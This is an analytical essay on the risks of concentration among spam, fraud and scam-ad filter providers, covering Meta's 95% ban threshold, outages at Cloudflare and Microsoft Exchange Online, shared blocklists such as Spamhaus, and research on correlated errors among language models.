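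The large providers' filters may also distrust mail from a self-run server, as Berezin pointed out, however well that server detects spam itself.

In return, the small service keeps control of the threshold. It can accept more spam because its users cannot risk missing a customer's order, or refuse more payments because its margins are thin. A customer of a large provider often gets some of this control through settings such as Stripe's, but a user of a free social network gets almost none. The provider then decides how certain it must be before it acts, and a more accurate filter does not determine how certain it should be.

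### The threshold that costs least

Suppose a filter estimates that an advertisement has probability *p* of being a scam. Let *B* be the loss from blocking a good ad and *M* the loss from missing a bad one. Blocking the ad does harm only if it was good, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*B*. Letting it run does harm only if it was a scam, so the expected loss is *pM*. Blocking is cheaper when

*pM* > (1 − *p*)*B*, that is, when *p* > *B* / (*B* + *M*).

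The threshold on the right doesn't depend on the filter's accuracy. A better filter gives more ads a probability near 0 or 100%, but a provider that counts the same losses will still use the same threshold. The formula also assumes that the estimates are calibrated, so that out of every 100 ads scored at 95%, about 95 turn out to be scams.

The result then depends on whose losses *B* and *M* include. Suppose a platform loses 20 dollars in income when it refuses an honest advertiser, but only one dollar, in complaints and damaged trust, when it runs a scam ad. The scam costs its victims 100 dollars, and the refusal costs the honest advertiser 80 dollars in profit.

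| Losses that count | *B* | *M* | Block above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform's | $20 | $1 | 95% |
| The platform's and the victims' | $20 | $101 | 17% |
| The platform's, the victims' and the honest advertiser's | $100 | $101 | 50% |

If the filter considers an ad 60% likely to be a scam, blocking it costs the platform 8 dollars on average and letting it run costs 60 cents, so the platform lets it run. Counting the victims' losses raises the cost of letting it run to more than 60 dollars. The last row shows the opposite mistake, in which a campaigner who counts only the victims' losses refuses many honest businesses and ignores what they lose.

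When a scam earns the platform more than it costs the platform, *M* in the formula is negative and the threshold rises above 100%, so a platform that cares only about its own money never blocks anything. In practice, platforms have other reasons to act, including their reputation with honest advertisers and laws that make providers pay for scams.

The rule applies to each item separately, so an average can mislead. In the earlier payments example, the filter blocked 800 frauds and 4,995 legitimate purchases. Blocking them all is worthwhile overall if a missed fraud costs more than about 6.2 times as much as a wrongly blocked purchase. Even then, the least suspicious of the blocked payments may have had only a 2% chance of being fraudulent, and it would be better to let those through.

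### Meta's 95% rule

The dollar amounts above are invented, but the 95% threshold has a real counterpart. According to internal Meta documents that Reuters began reporting on in November 2025, Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the reports.

By the same formula, a threshold *t* implies a ratio of losses *B*/*M* = *t*/(1 − *t*). At 95% the ratio is 19, so a company that chose this threshold to minimise its costs would be treating the loss from turning away one honest advertiser as equal to the loss from letting 19 scammers through. Reuters did not report that Meta made this calculation. A ban should have a higher threshold than the removal of a single ad, because a banned honest business loses all of its advertising on the platform. Even so, a ratio of 19 is hard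 to defend if the victims' lost savings are counted.

Meta sells advertising space by auction, and it made suspected fraudsters below the line bid more to win. This reduces the number of scam ads that people see, but raises Meta's income from each one that still runs. Honest advertisers wrongly scored as suspicious presumably pay the surcharge too. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that the surcharge was meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that testing after the change showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue overall. If so, the surcharge wasn't a way to make money from fraud, though it still let many suspected fraudsters advertise.

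Other documents treated lost scam income as a cost to be limited. A manager wrote that in the first half of 2025, the team that vetted questionable advertisers could not take actions costing Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. This limit included revenue lost from both ads blocked by mistake and scams blocked correctly. Stone replied that the figure came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit.

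The plainest evidence that Meta could detect more than it removed comes from its business in China, where companies buy ads aimed at people abroad. Meta calculated that 19% of this revenue came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. A dedicated team cut the share to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back up to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure but had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams worldwide.

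When Meta's filter flagged ads bought through the company's largest Chinese agencies, the ads kept running until a person had reviewed them, which could take days or never happen. Meta called this "mistake prevention", and human review does protect honest advertisers from the filter's mistakes. But Meta could have held the ads during the review. According to one internal document, the delay gave scammers enough time to reach a huge audience.

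Size alone doesn't explain how well a platform controls fraud. Google and Meta are both enormous, yet an internal Meta review in April 2025 concluded from fraudsters' discussions that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta than on Google. The review didn't give reasons, but one difference is that Google had by then spent years extending identity checks to all its advertisers, while Meta had balked at the cost, which it estimated at about $2 billion plus up to 4.8% of its revenue.

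### How much Meta earned, and what has happened since

Late in 2024, Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. This figure attracted the most attention, but Stone called it "rough and overly-inclusive" and declined to give a corrected one. The Media Leader's *Meta admits revenue from fraud and scam ads* (2026) reported that Rima Amin, a security policy manager at Meta, told a London conference early in 2026 that real scams "might" have made up 3 to 4% of revenue. She said the 10% also included merely suspicious ads and ads from legitimate businesses that scammers had copied.

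The Media Leader puts Meta's lower range at between $5 billion and $7 billion. Meta's objection to the 10% figure is reasonable, since the estimate also covered ads for casinos and other banned goods that aren't necessarily frauds. But its lower range is close to the roughly $7 billion a year that the documents attribute to scam ads with clear signs of fraud. The dispute about the total does little to explain why those ads ran.

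Meta has since tightened its checks. Verified advertisers brought in 55% of its ad revenue in 2024 and 70% in 2025, and the company aims for 90% by the end of 2026. Meta told The Record that the remainder would come from low-risk businesses such as local ice cream shops. This threshold is defensible if Meta judges soundly which businesses are low-risk.

Meta also states in *Scams Are Bad for Business* (2025) that user reports of scam ads fell by more than half in 15 months. That is encouraging, but people may stop reporting scams if nothing happens when they do. Meta's safety staff estimated in 2023 that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scam messages, and users who had that experience might not bother to report an ad.

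American courts have so far made platforms pay little for the scams they miss. Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed two proposed class actions, over nearly $30 million in investors' losses, because federal securities law barred the claims. In June, MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026) reported that another judge had thrown out a case about fraudulent property ads. In September, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026), Meta argued that its terms of service do not promise the "impossible task" of shielding users from all misleading content. No filter can do that, but this doesn't answer a complaint about where the company set the threshold.

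Europe may prove more expensive for Meta. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission provisionally found that the company had broken the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta failed to assess the risk of scam ads properly or to adapt its detection to fake accounts that post them in bulk. The Commission wants Meta to verify who is behind its ads and to exchange warning signs with banks. ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026) reported that Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and cited the accounts and ads it had removed. Meta can still reply before the Commission decides.

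A final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of Meta's worldwide annual turnover, or more than $12 billion based on 2025 revenue of more than $200 billion. In internal documents seen by Reuters, Meta had anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion, compared with income of $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads that carried the greatest legal risk.

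## Estimating the damage when one provider fails

Meta let suspected scammers keep advertising because it had chosen a high threshold for banning them. Filters also fail by accident, and an accident at a provider with millions of users can affect all of them within minutes. The damage depends on how the filter fails. It may stop working, which often stops the traffic it checks as well. It may block too much, so that honest people lose messages, payments or posts. Or it may keep running but silently let more abuse through. The website-protection company Cloudflare had all three kinds of failure on a single day.

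### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request to its customers' websites is to come from a bot. The model depends on a file that lists its *features*, the traits of a request that it uses. Cloudflare builds a new file every five minutes and sends it to all its machines so that the model can keep up with attackers.

According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers widened the permissions of some database accounts at 11:05 UTC as part of a security improvement. One of these accounts ran the query that built the feature file. The query specified a table but not its database, and the account now had access to a second version of that table. As a result, the query listed features more than once and the file more than doubled in size. The traffic software normally used about 60 features and had a limit of 200. The faulty file exceeded that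 limit, so the software crashed when loading it, and visitors to customers' websites saw an error page.

The first errors reached customers at 11:28, and an automated test caught them three minutes later. Engineers were changing the database in stages, so every five minutes the query produced a good or bad file depending on whether it ran on a part they had already changed. As these files reached the network, it kept failing and recovering. Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, happened to go down at the same time, and some of the team suspected an attack. The team was not confident that the file was to blame until 13:37. They distributed an older, working version at 14:30, and every service had recovered by 17:06. Diagnosis took more than two of the three hours between the first errors and the main repair.

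The damage from the file varied between websites because Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its traffic software to a new one. The new version returned errors for any request that needed a bot score. The old version kept working but could not calculate scores, so it gave every request a zero. A low score means a bot, so customers on the old version who had told Cloudflare to block bots turned away large numbers of real people. Those who didn't use the score in their rules were unaffected.

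Meanwhile, Cloudflare's email filter kept delivering mail but caught less spam because it had lost one of its sources on the reputation of sending addresses. Cloudflare observed no critical effect on customers and didn't publish an estimate of how much extra spam got through.

Most customers who weren't already logged in also could not reach the settings that would have let them switch off the faulty service. Cloudflare's login page used Turnstile, the company's tool for telling people from bots, which had failed too.

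Some companies got around the outage by editing their DNS records to send visitors straight to their own servers. The first did this at about 11:48, just as Cloudflare acknowledged the problem, according to ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025). The social network X followed at around 13:40 and became reachable again, but it had no Cloudflare bot filter until it switched back the next day. It was also slower for distant users, with the network delay from Tokyo rising from about 1 millisecond to 112. Other companies stayed off Cloudflare for more than a day. Krebs on Security (2025) published a list of questions for companies that had improvised, including who had approved the changes and whether anyone planned to undo them. A hasty bypass can leave a website unprotected long after the outage ends.

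### What Cloudflare changed

On 5 December 2025, less than three weeks later, Cloudflare failed again for about 25 minutes, affecting 28% of the applications behind its network. Staff had been trying to protect customers from a newly discovered weakness in React, a popular tool for building websites. In both cases Cloudflare had sent a settings change to its whole network within seconds, whereas it released new software in stages and watched for errors at each one.

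Cloudflare responded with a programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small", which took priority over all other work and which it announced was complete in May 2026 (Cloudflare, 2026). Most changes in settings now go out gradually, and software reverses them if errors rise. A machine that cannot read a new feature file keeps using the old one or, if it has none, lets traffic through without the bot check. Cloudflare also built emergency routes to 18 key internal services, because its own security checks had locked out some engineers trying to make repairs. More than 200 staff practised using these routes in April 2026.

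Cloudflare believes that the finished work would have prevented both outages, which is plausible since it directly addresses their common cause. But staged release gives a bot that a new feature file would have caught longer to operate. Cloudflare sent these files out quickly because attackers change their methods quickly, though it considers near-instant release rarely necessary. Free customers also bear more of the risk of a bad update, because Cloudflare sends some updates to them first.

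The largest outage that a defence tool has caused began on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff at airlines, hospitals and banks had to repair many of the machines by hand.

### Exchange Online, 5 to 12 February 2026

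Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, kept running throughout its failure in February 2026, but its filter quarantined legitimate messages. Microsoft had updated a rule that detects malicious web links to catch more sophisticated spam and phishing, and the rule also matched legitimate links. Microsoft's closing notice, *EX1227432* (2026), dates the incident from 00:26 UTC on 5 February to 14:00 on 12 February, just over seven and a half days.

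The notices collected in IsDown's *Some users' legitimate email messages may be marked as phishing and quarantined* (2026) show why recovery took so long. The first dates from about 15 hours after the rule began to misfire. Two hours later Microsoft had found that its filter was misjudging links, and it began adding the affected ones to a list of approved addresses. By the next morning it expected new mail to be safe, but then more customers reported quarantined messages. On 9 February Microsoft found a fault in the process of unblocking the links that it had to fix before releasing the mail. It did not confirm until 12 February that new messages were no longer being caught, and it was still releasing old ones then.

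Cloudflare could repair most of the damage by restoring one old file. Microsoft had to correct its filter's rule and also find every message the filter had wrongly held and deliver it, often days late.

Microsoft described the victims as "some users" in these notices and gave no number. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails* reported that the fault affected both incoming and outgoing mail, and suggested that companies might have missed payment deadlines or lost contracts. The article documents no such losses, but they would be hard to document, because a company that never sees an invitation to bid doesn't know that it has lost the bid. If nobody had noticed the fault for a month, Microsoft would have started permanently deleting legitimate messages, because it keeps quarantined mail for only 30 days.

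Microsoft promised in its closing notice to review how it introduces such rules. The notice doesn't mention staged release or any other specific change, so customers have little basis for judging whether the same thing could happen again.

It happened again in a different form that November, when Microsoft updated the spam rules for its consumer addresses, including Outlook.com and Hotmail, and its servers began to reject some legitimate mail. Recipients could not find these messages in any folder because Microsoft had never accepted them, according to Windows Central's *That missing Outlook email may never have arrived*. The senders should have received an error notice, and some got through on a second attempt. Microsoft withdrew the update. Rejection does less harm than quarantine if a person reads the notice, because quarantine may leave both parties unaware of the message. It does more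 harm if the sender is an automated system that ignores the notice, because the message is then lost, whereas quarantine would have kept it.

### Facebook, March 2020

Facebook's failure involved far less delay and possibly more harm per hour. On 17 March 2020, six days after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, Facebook began removing posts that linked to coronavirus articles from established news organisations. It told the people who had posted them that they had broken its spam rules.

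Guy Rosen, who was in charge of safety and integrity at Facebook, explained on Twitter that the cause was a fault in an automated system that removes links to abusive websites. The fault affected posts on all subjects, but people noticed it first in coronavirus posts because they were sharing so much news about the pandemic. Facebook had restored the posts by the following day.

Facebook had just sent its contract moderators home because of the pandemic, and Alex Stamos, its former head of security, publicly wondered whether the software was going wrong because fewer people were watching it. Rosen denied any connection. Outsiders could not check his denial, since Facebook published no technical account like Cloudflare's and Rosen did not say how many posts it had removed.

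Restoring a post doesn't recover the readers it missed while it was down, because Facebook mostly shows people recent posts. A link to new advice on closing schools might have reached hundreds of people on the day it was posted, but almost nobody if it was restored a day later. Some of the damage was therefore permanent, even though Facebook could truthfully say it had restored everything.

### Visa Europe, June 2018

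None of these incidents gives a good count of what people lost. The best evidence comes from a payment failure that was not caused by a filter, when a network switch broke down in Visa's main European data centre on Friday 1 June 2018. A fraud filter sits on the same route between the shop and the customer's bank, so the incident gives some idea of what a broken filter could do if it stopped payments.

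Charlotte Hogg, then the head of Visa Europe, explained the fault in a letter to the British Parliament's Treasury Committee. Visa had two data centres, and either could handle all its European payments. But a switch at one centre failed only partly, and the backup switch did not take over. The faulty centre kept trying to synchronise its records with the healthy one, creating a backlog that slowed the healthy one too. Visa took until that evening to shut the faulty system off completely, and it fully recovered at 00:45 on Saturday, about ten hours after the trouble began at 14:35.

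During those hours people tried to make 51.2 million payments with European Visa cards, and 5.2 million failed. The failure rate was about 35% during two peaks that lasted an hour in total, and about 7% the rest of the time. Visa replaced the faulty parts and went ahead with a planned move of its European payments to its global system. In 2019 the Bank of England ordered Visa Europe to carry out the recommendations of an independent review.

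Turning 5.2 million failures into money requires two more numbers, the share of purchases that people never completed and the loss on each. Suppose shoppers gave up on a quarter of them, and each abandoned purchase cost the shop and the shopper £20 between them. The loss would then be

5,200,000 × 0.25 × £20 = £26 million.

Both assumptions are invented, and the first probably varies with the size of the outage. Nine out of ten payment attempts were working that Friday, so most failed payments could succeed on a second or third attempt. If a fraud filter had blocked every Visa payment for the same ten hours, it would have stopped about ten times as many payments, and trying again would not have helped. Buyers would have abandoned a larger share of the blocked purchases, so the loss would have been more than ten times as large.

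### Why silent failures leave the least evidence

An outage is obvious to everyone it affects, and wrongly blocked users often complain eventually. But when a filter misses more abuse than usual, nobody is in a good position to notice, because a person who receives a scam email doesn't know that last week's filter would have caught it.

Suppose a provider scores 10 million payments a day, of which 10,000 are fraudulent. Its filter catches 80% of the fraudulent payments and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the legitimate ones, or about 50,000. One day a data source stops updating, and the filter catches only 70% of the fraud.

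| Per day | Before the fault | After the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds blocked | 8,000 | 7,000 |
| Frauds let through | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| All payments blocked | about 57,950 | about 56,950 |

The total number of blocked payments falls by less than 2%, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation. If someone looks only at the blocked frauds, a fall from 8,000 to 7,000 a day could still mean that criminals are trying less often. The rise in frauds let through is a better signal, but the provider learns about them from cardholders' disputes, which can arrive weeks later. If the provider takes 45 days to notice, 45,000 extra frauds will have succeeded. Even then, it has to work out whether its filter got worse or criminals found better methods.

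Email filters have an even weaker signal, and filters for influence operations have almost none. A provider also has little reason to publicise such a fault, because customers won't demand an explanation for something they haven't noticed, and announcing the fault before repairing it would help attackers.

As a result, most known cases came to light because of some other event. Cloudflare mentioned its weakened spam filter in a list of services affected by the November outage. The forgeries that attackers sent through Proofpoint's servers in early 2024 are a rare example of a failure that was discovered independently, although those servers had not broken down. The shortage of recorded cases is therefore weak evidence that silent failures are rare, and an estimate of a provider's risk based only on its published outages will be too low.

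### One large provider or ten small ones

Outages are easier to count, so they are a better place to test the claim that concentration makes failure more expensive. Suppose ten filter providers each serve a tenth of a country's 10 million users, and each is down for ten hours a year. Together they cost

10 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 100 million user-hours.

If one provider serves everybody and is also down for ten hours, the loss is 10,000,000 × 10, or again 100 million user-hours. Concentration doesn't change this total, but it makes all the lost hours fall at the same time.

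The measure treats every lost hour as equally bad, however many other people lose the same hour. But people usually have substitutes. A shopper whose card fails can try another. Suppose each user has one fallback, and the chance that it depends on a given provider equals that provider's market share. When a provider with a tenth of the market fails, a tenth of the population loses its first choice, and a tenth of those people lose their fallback too, so only 1% of the population is stranded. If one provider has the whole market, its failure strands everyone.

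In general, if a provider has a share *s* of the market, its failure strands *s* × *s* = *s*² of the population. The harm rises with the square of the share. The ten small providers strand 1% of the population for ten hours each, or 100 hours in all:

10 × 0.1² × 10 = 1.

The single provider causes 1² × 10 = 10 units of harm on the same scale, where one unit is leaving the whole population without service for an hour. That is ten times the harm the ten small providers cause with the same number of hours down. To do no more harm than they do, it can be down for only one hour a year.

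The answer depends heavily on how many fallbacks people have.

| Fallbacks per user | Harm grows with | Ten small providers, 10 hours each | One provider, 10 hours | Hours at which the single provider breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | *s* | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| One | *s*² | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Two | *s*³ | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 (6 minutes) |

The middle row also gives the Herfindahl index a practical meaning. If every provider is down for the same number of hours, the harm is that number multiplied by the sum of the squared shares, which is the index divided by 10,000. In the earlier example of three providers with an index of 3,800, ten hours of downtime each would cause a harm of 3.8, compared with 1 for the ten small providers and 10 for the single provider.

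The calculation for the ten small providers assumes that they rarely fail together. If their failures are independent, the overlaps add only about 1% to the harm. If all ten depend on the same component and it breaks, the harm is as great as when a single provider fails.

Harm might also rise less steeply than the square. A widespread outage is easier to excuse. A lawyer who misses a deadline because one small mail host failed may have to prove the failure, but a court will already know if half the country's email was down. Large outages also get attention sooner. Cloudflare's customers, for example, began to leave within minutes of its announcement. Some services are also less urgent. If the receiving server is unreachable, a sending mail server normally keeps trying for several days, so most messages only arrive late, but a person at a supermarket till can't wait until the evening to pay.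 The square is a reasonable first guess for payments, but something closer to a simple count of user-hours is probably better for ordinary email.

### Are large providers that much more reliable?

A defender of concentration can accept the calculation and reply that a large provider will be down for much less time because it has several data centres and round-the-clock staff.

Cloudflare's record partly supports this. It described the November outage as its worst since 2019 and the only one in more than six years to stop most of its core traffic. The three hours between the first errors and the main repair average about 30 minutes a year over six years, which is within the one-hour limit, but they were three times the limit for 2025 alone. One event in six years is also too little evidence to establish how often such outages happen. If they occur at random, a 95% confidence interval runs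 from almost one a year to fewer than one every two centuries. Smaller failures, such as the one in December 2025, would add to the downtime.

Microsoft's recent record is worse. In *Microsoft 365 Quarterly Uptime Number Sinks to New Low* (2026), Tony Redmond, who co-writes a handbook for administrators of Microsoft's office services, reported that the services were available for 99.526% of the first quarter of 2026, the lowest figure since his records began in 2013. He puts the interruption at about 614 minutes, or just over ten hours. The small providers in the example lost that much time over a whole year.

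The figure is an average over all customers and services, so some customers lost much more and others almost nothing. One incident alone lasted nine hours and 50 minutes on 22 and 23 January, according to Microsoft's *MO1221364* (2026). The figure also leaves out most of the effects of a faulty filter. For example, Exchange Online was running throughout the week in February when it was quarantining legitimate mail.

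The largest failure came on 12 November, when people around the world lost access to their Exchange Online mailboxes. Microsoft put the duration at 23 hours and 50 minutes. *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* reports that Redmond's own organisation received no email for nearly 18 hours. A customer affected for the full length of both this outage and January's lost more than 33 hours of service.

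Microsoft's incident report of 20 November 2026 attributes the outage to a hidden defect in Windows, not to a filter. The defect affected servers only in the configuration that Exchange Online uses. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, and Microsoft had moved traffic from Teams, its meeting and chat service, onto the same servers. They stopped responding when North American demand peaked. Standard Windows installations did not have the defect, so other companies' experience with Windows could not have exposed it. Very large providers often build systems that nobody else runs, and they have to find the faults themselves. The outage also disrupted Microsoft Defender, the company's security software, so customers who had bought their mailboxes and their protection from Microsoft had trouble with both.

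Small providers seldom publish their outage records, so it is impossible to say whether this is better or worse than theirs. A company with a single mail server might easily lose 50 hours a year, or lose none for years and then a whole week. If Microsoft's first quarter of 2026 were typical, its customers would lose about 41 hours a year. Someone defending concentration would then need to show that ten small providers would each lose more than 41 hours a year, if harm is counted in user-hours. If harm rises with the square of the share, they would need to show that each would lose more than 410 hours, or 17 days.

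Microsoft promises its customers 99.9% availability for each service each month, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month and nearly nine hours in a year. Under the square rule, a single provider that only just kept this promise would do as much damage as ten small providers that were each down for about 88 hours a year. Many badly run servers may be that unreliable, but a competent regional provider probably isn't. The promise is also weaker than it looks, because a customer whose service falls short can claim only a credit on its bill, based on what it pays Microsoft and not on what it lost while its email was down.

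## Testing whether different providers make the same mistakes

The case for ten small providers assumed that when one fails a user, another will serve them. This is less certain with mistakes than with outages, because the second filter may flag the same thing as the first. When a payment processor wrongly closes a shop's account, the shop loses a day's sales if a rival accepts it the next day, but it may have to shut down if every rival's filter rejects it too. A regulator therefore has to find out how often the providers are wrong about the same items, as well as how many providers there are.

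### The chance that two filters both err

Suppose each of two filters makes a mistake on a share *p* of items. If their mistakes are unrelated, both err on *p*² of the items. If the filters are identical, both err on *p*. The correlation *r* places a real pair between these extremes. It is the amount by which the joint error rate exceeds *p*², divided by the most by which it could exceed it, *p* − *p*². Rearranging gives

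probability that both err = *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*).

The table applies this to filters that each wrongly refuse 1% of honest shops and miss 5% of scams. The "at least one" rows give the sum of the two filters' error rates minus the joint rate.

| | Unrelated (*r* = 0) | *r* = 0.5 | Identical (*r* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest shops that both refuse | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 0.5% (about 1 in 200) | 1% (1 in 100) |
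| Honest shops that at least one refuses | 1.99% | 1.5% | 1% |
| Scams that both miss | 0.25% | 2.6% | 5% |
| Scams that at least one misses | 9.75% | 7.4% | 5% |

In a country with a million honest online shops, if two filters each wrongly block 1% of them, 100 shops will be blocked by both when the filters' errors are unrelated, and 10,000 when the errors are identical. A correlation (*r*) of 0.5 gives 5,050, about fifty times as many as unrelated errors, and even *r* = 0.1 gives 1,090. When errors are rare, *r* is roughly the share of one filter's mistakes that the other repeats, so even a small correlation can produce many more shared mistakes than chance would.

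Each of the two filters refuses 10,000 honest shops whether or not their mistakes are correlated, but correlation affects how many shops are refused by both. If the mistakes are unrelated, the filters refuse nearly 20,000 shops between them, and almost all of those shops still have an alternative. Identical filters refuse the same 10,000 shops, which then have no alternative.

Which row matters depends on how the filters are combined. An honest shop needs only one processor to accept it, so it benefits when processors make different mistakes. A fraudulent shop also needs only one, so it has the best chance of getting an account when the filters' mistakes are unrelated. A card payment has to pass both Stripe's filter and the bank's, so filters that make different mistakes stop more fraud but also block more honest customers.

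Scammers who want to reach everyone, by contrast, benefit when filters make the same mistakes. A message that has got past one filter has a 5% chance of getting past an unrelated one, but a chance of about 52% if *r* is 0.5. The table also assumes that scams arrive at random, whereas a serious scammer rewrites a message until it passes. If the filters share a blind spot, the scammer has to find it only once to get past all of them, instead of searching for a new one in each.

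### Shared lists and the Scaleway listing

The simplest cause of correlation is a shared list. Suppose that half of each filter's wrongful blocks come from mistaken entries on a list that both filters use, and the other half come from its own separate errors. Then *r* is about 0.5, and about 1 honest shop in 200 is refused by both filters, almost always because of the list. Adding a third or a tenth filter that uses the same list hardly reduces the share of honest shops that every filter refuses. Three unrelated filters would all refuse only one honest shop in a million.

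In December 2026, mail from some customers of Scaleway, a French company that rents out servers and hosts websites, stopped arriving reliably after Spamhaus put several of the company's IP address ranges on its main blocklist, the SBL. *Email deliverability degradation due to Spamhaus SBL listings* (outages.live, 2026) reproduces Scaleway's notice of 1 December, which covers its web hosting products. *Scaleway Hosting Email Hit by Spamhaus SBL Listings* (Touil, 2026) reports that the affected customers had dedicated addresses, meaning that each paid for an address no other customer used.

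Having a dedicated IP address does not protect a sender if Spamhaus lists the whole range around it. Spamhaus lists addresses it believes spammers control, use or have been given access to, and an entry can cover one address or a range. If it lists a range that contains both a spammer's server and a bakery's, every receiving server that refuses listed addresses will refuse the bakery's mail. The bakery then has to send from an address outside the range or wait for Spamhaus to remove the entry. Changing only its own mailbox provider would not help, because its customers' providers are the ones refusing the mail.

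Scaleway's first notices did not include the reason for the listing or the number of receivers that refused mail. Spamhaus may well have had good evidence of abuse in those ranges, and a listing can be justified as a way to press a host to remove spammers. But it also leads many receivers at once to refuse mail from neighbouring customers who did nothing wrong.

By 3 December a second list, UCEPROTECT, had listed several of Scaleway's ranges and, at its broadest level, the company's entire network. outages.live's *Email deliverability degradation due to UCEPROTECT Level 2 and Level 3 listings* (2026) includes Scaleway's warning that the effect would depend on the policies of the receiving mail servers. UCEPROTECT had also listed Scaleway's network in early 2021 and refused to make an exception. After investigating for two weeks, Scaleway decided to do nothing. Scaleway's *UCEPROTECT ASN Blacklist*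 (2021) explains that the list had little or no effect on mail because hardly anyone used it. The damage from a mistaken entry therefore grows with the number of receivers that act on the list, and a regulator looking for dangerous common dependencies should start with the lists that most receivers use.

Spamhaus and UCEPROTECT are separate organisations, but both judged customers by their neighbours. A bakery in a bad address range would fail both checks for the same reason, so a receiver that consulted both might mistake the results for two independent opinions. Filters that share no data can still make the same mistake if they use the same method.

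A small mistake by one sender can put a shared IP address on a blocklist. In August 2025 Mesh, an email security company, found that Spamhaus had listed one of the IP addresses Mesh uses to send its customers' mail. Mesh's *[EU/US] Outbound IP RBL Listing* (2025) traces the listing to one person who had written to a domain resembling a well-known brand's. The messages were harmless, but Spamhaus owned the domain and used it as a trap for spammers. Mesh stopped using the address and expected no lasting effect on delivery, but a company with only one sending address could not have switched to another.

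Such cases seem to be uncommon. Rathbun (2025), who helps honest senders get their mail delivered, described similar trouble among clients as rare when commenting on the mistaken listing of the network engineers' mailing list. But mistaken entries that occur once in thousands of cases can still account for most of the errors that filters share, because the filters' other errors seldom coincide.

Sometimes receivers share the same filter, not just the same list. In August 2026 Twilio, which sends messages for businesses, reported that Microsoft was refusing mail from certain addresses at many domains whose mailboxes it hosts. The recipients were different organisations, and Microsoft's status page showed no fault. For a blocked sender with a hundred business customers, those on Microsoft's service were in effect a single recipient (*r* = 1).

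### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Two providers could stop using shared lists and still make the same mistakes if their filters use similar AI models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. They compared every pair among 349 models on 12,032 questions from one public leaderboard, and every pair among 71 models on 14,042 questions from another.

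On the smaller leaderboard, each question had three wrong options, so when two models both answered wrongly, random guessing would have led them to the same option a third of the time. They chose the same one 60% of the time. On the larger leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing.

Pairs of models from the same company agreed more often, as did pairs built on the same underlying architecture. Pairs of accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. On the smaller leaderboard, a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with others about 5 percentage points more often, while models from the same company agreed only 2 points more often. So a provider that replaces its model with a better one from a rival may also start making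 more of the same mistakes as everybody else. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but this pattern gives no reason to expect the much stronger models of late 2026 to be more varied.

Models from different suppliers can make nearly identical mistakes. A model from Google and another from Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, both failed on about 22% of the questions, and they chose the same wrong answer in 99.87% of those cases. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A platform that used one to check the other would have caught almost none of these errors.

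They also had one model mark another's answers. The marking model accepted wrong answers that matched its own, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially ones from the same company. A platform that uses a second language model to review the first one's decisions to remove posts would have the same problem, because the reviewer would catch careless errors but approve those it would have made itself.

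None of these percentages can go into the formula as *r*. They measure how often models give the same answer when both are wrong, and two filters that can only block a message or let it through always give the same answer when both are wrong. A third test comes closer to measuring *r*. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions and compared a subset of the ratings with human ones. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences between each model's ratings and the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65.

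Even that figure is probably too high for this purpose, because if the human rater misjudged a résumé, two models that were both right could seem to have made the same mistake. Tests of fraud filters have the same problem.

### Four million job applications

Research on shared mistakes grew out of hiring, where many employers rent software to sort applications. Hiring is only an analogy for fraud filtering, but it has the best records of what happens when the same person applies to many employers.

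*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses a mathematical model to study *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many decision-makers use the same algorithm. In the model, firms take turns hiring their favourite remaining candidate, and each ranks candidates using either its own judgement or a more accurate shared algorithm. Each firm may sensibly choose the algorithm, yet together they can hire worse candidates than if all had used their own judgement. This is because an independent second opinion can correct errors that a shared ranking would repeat.

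Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, extended the idea to systems that differ but share components, such as training data or an underlying model. They proposed that the more components these systems share, the more people will get bad outcomes from all of them.

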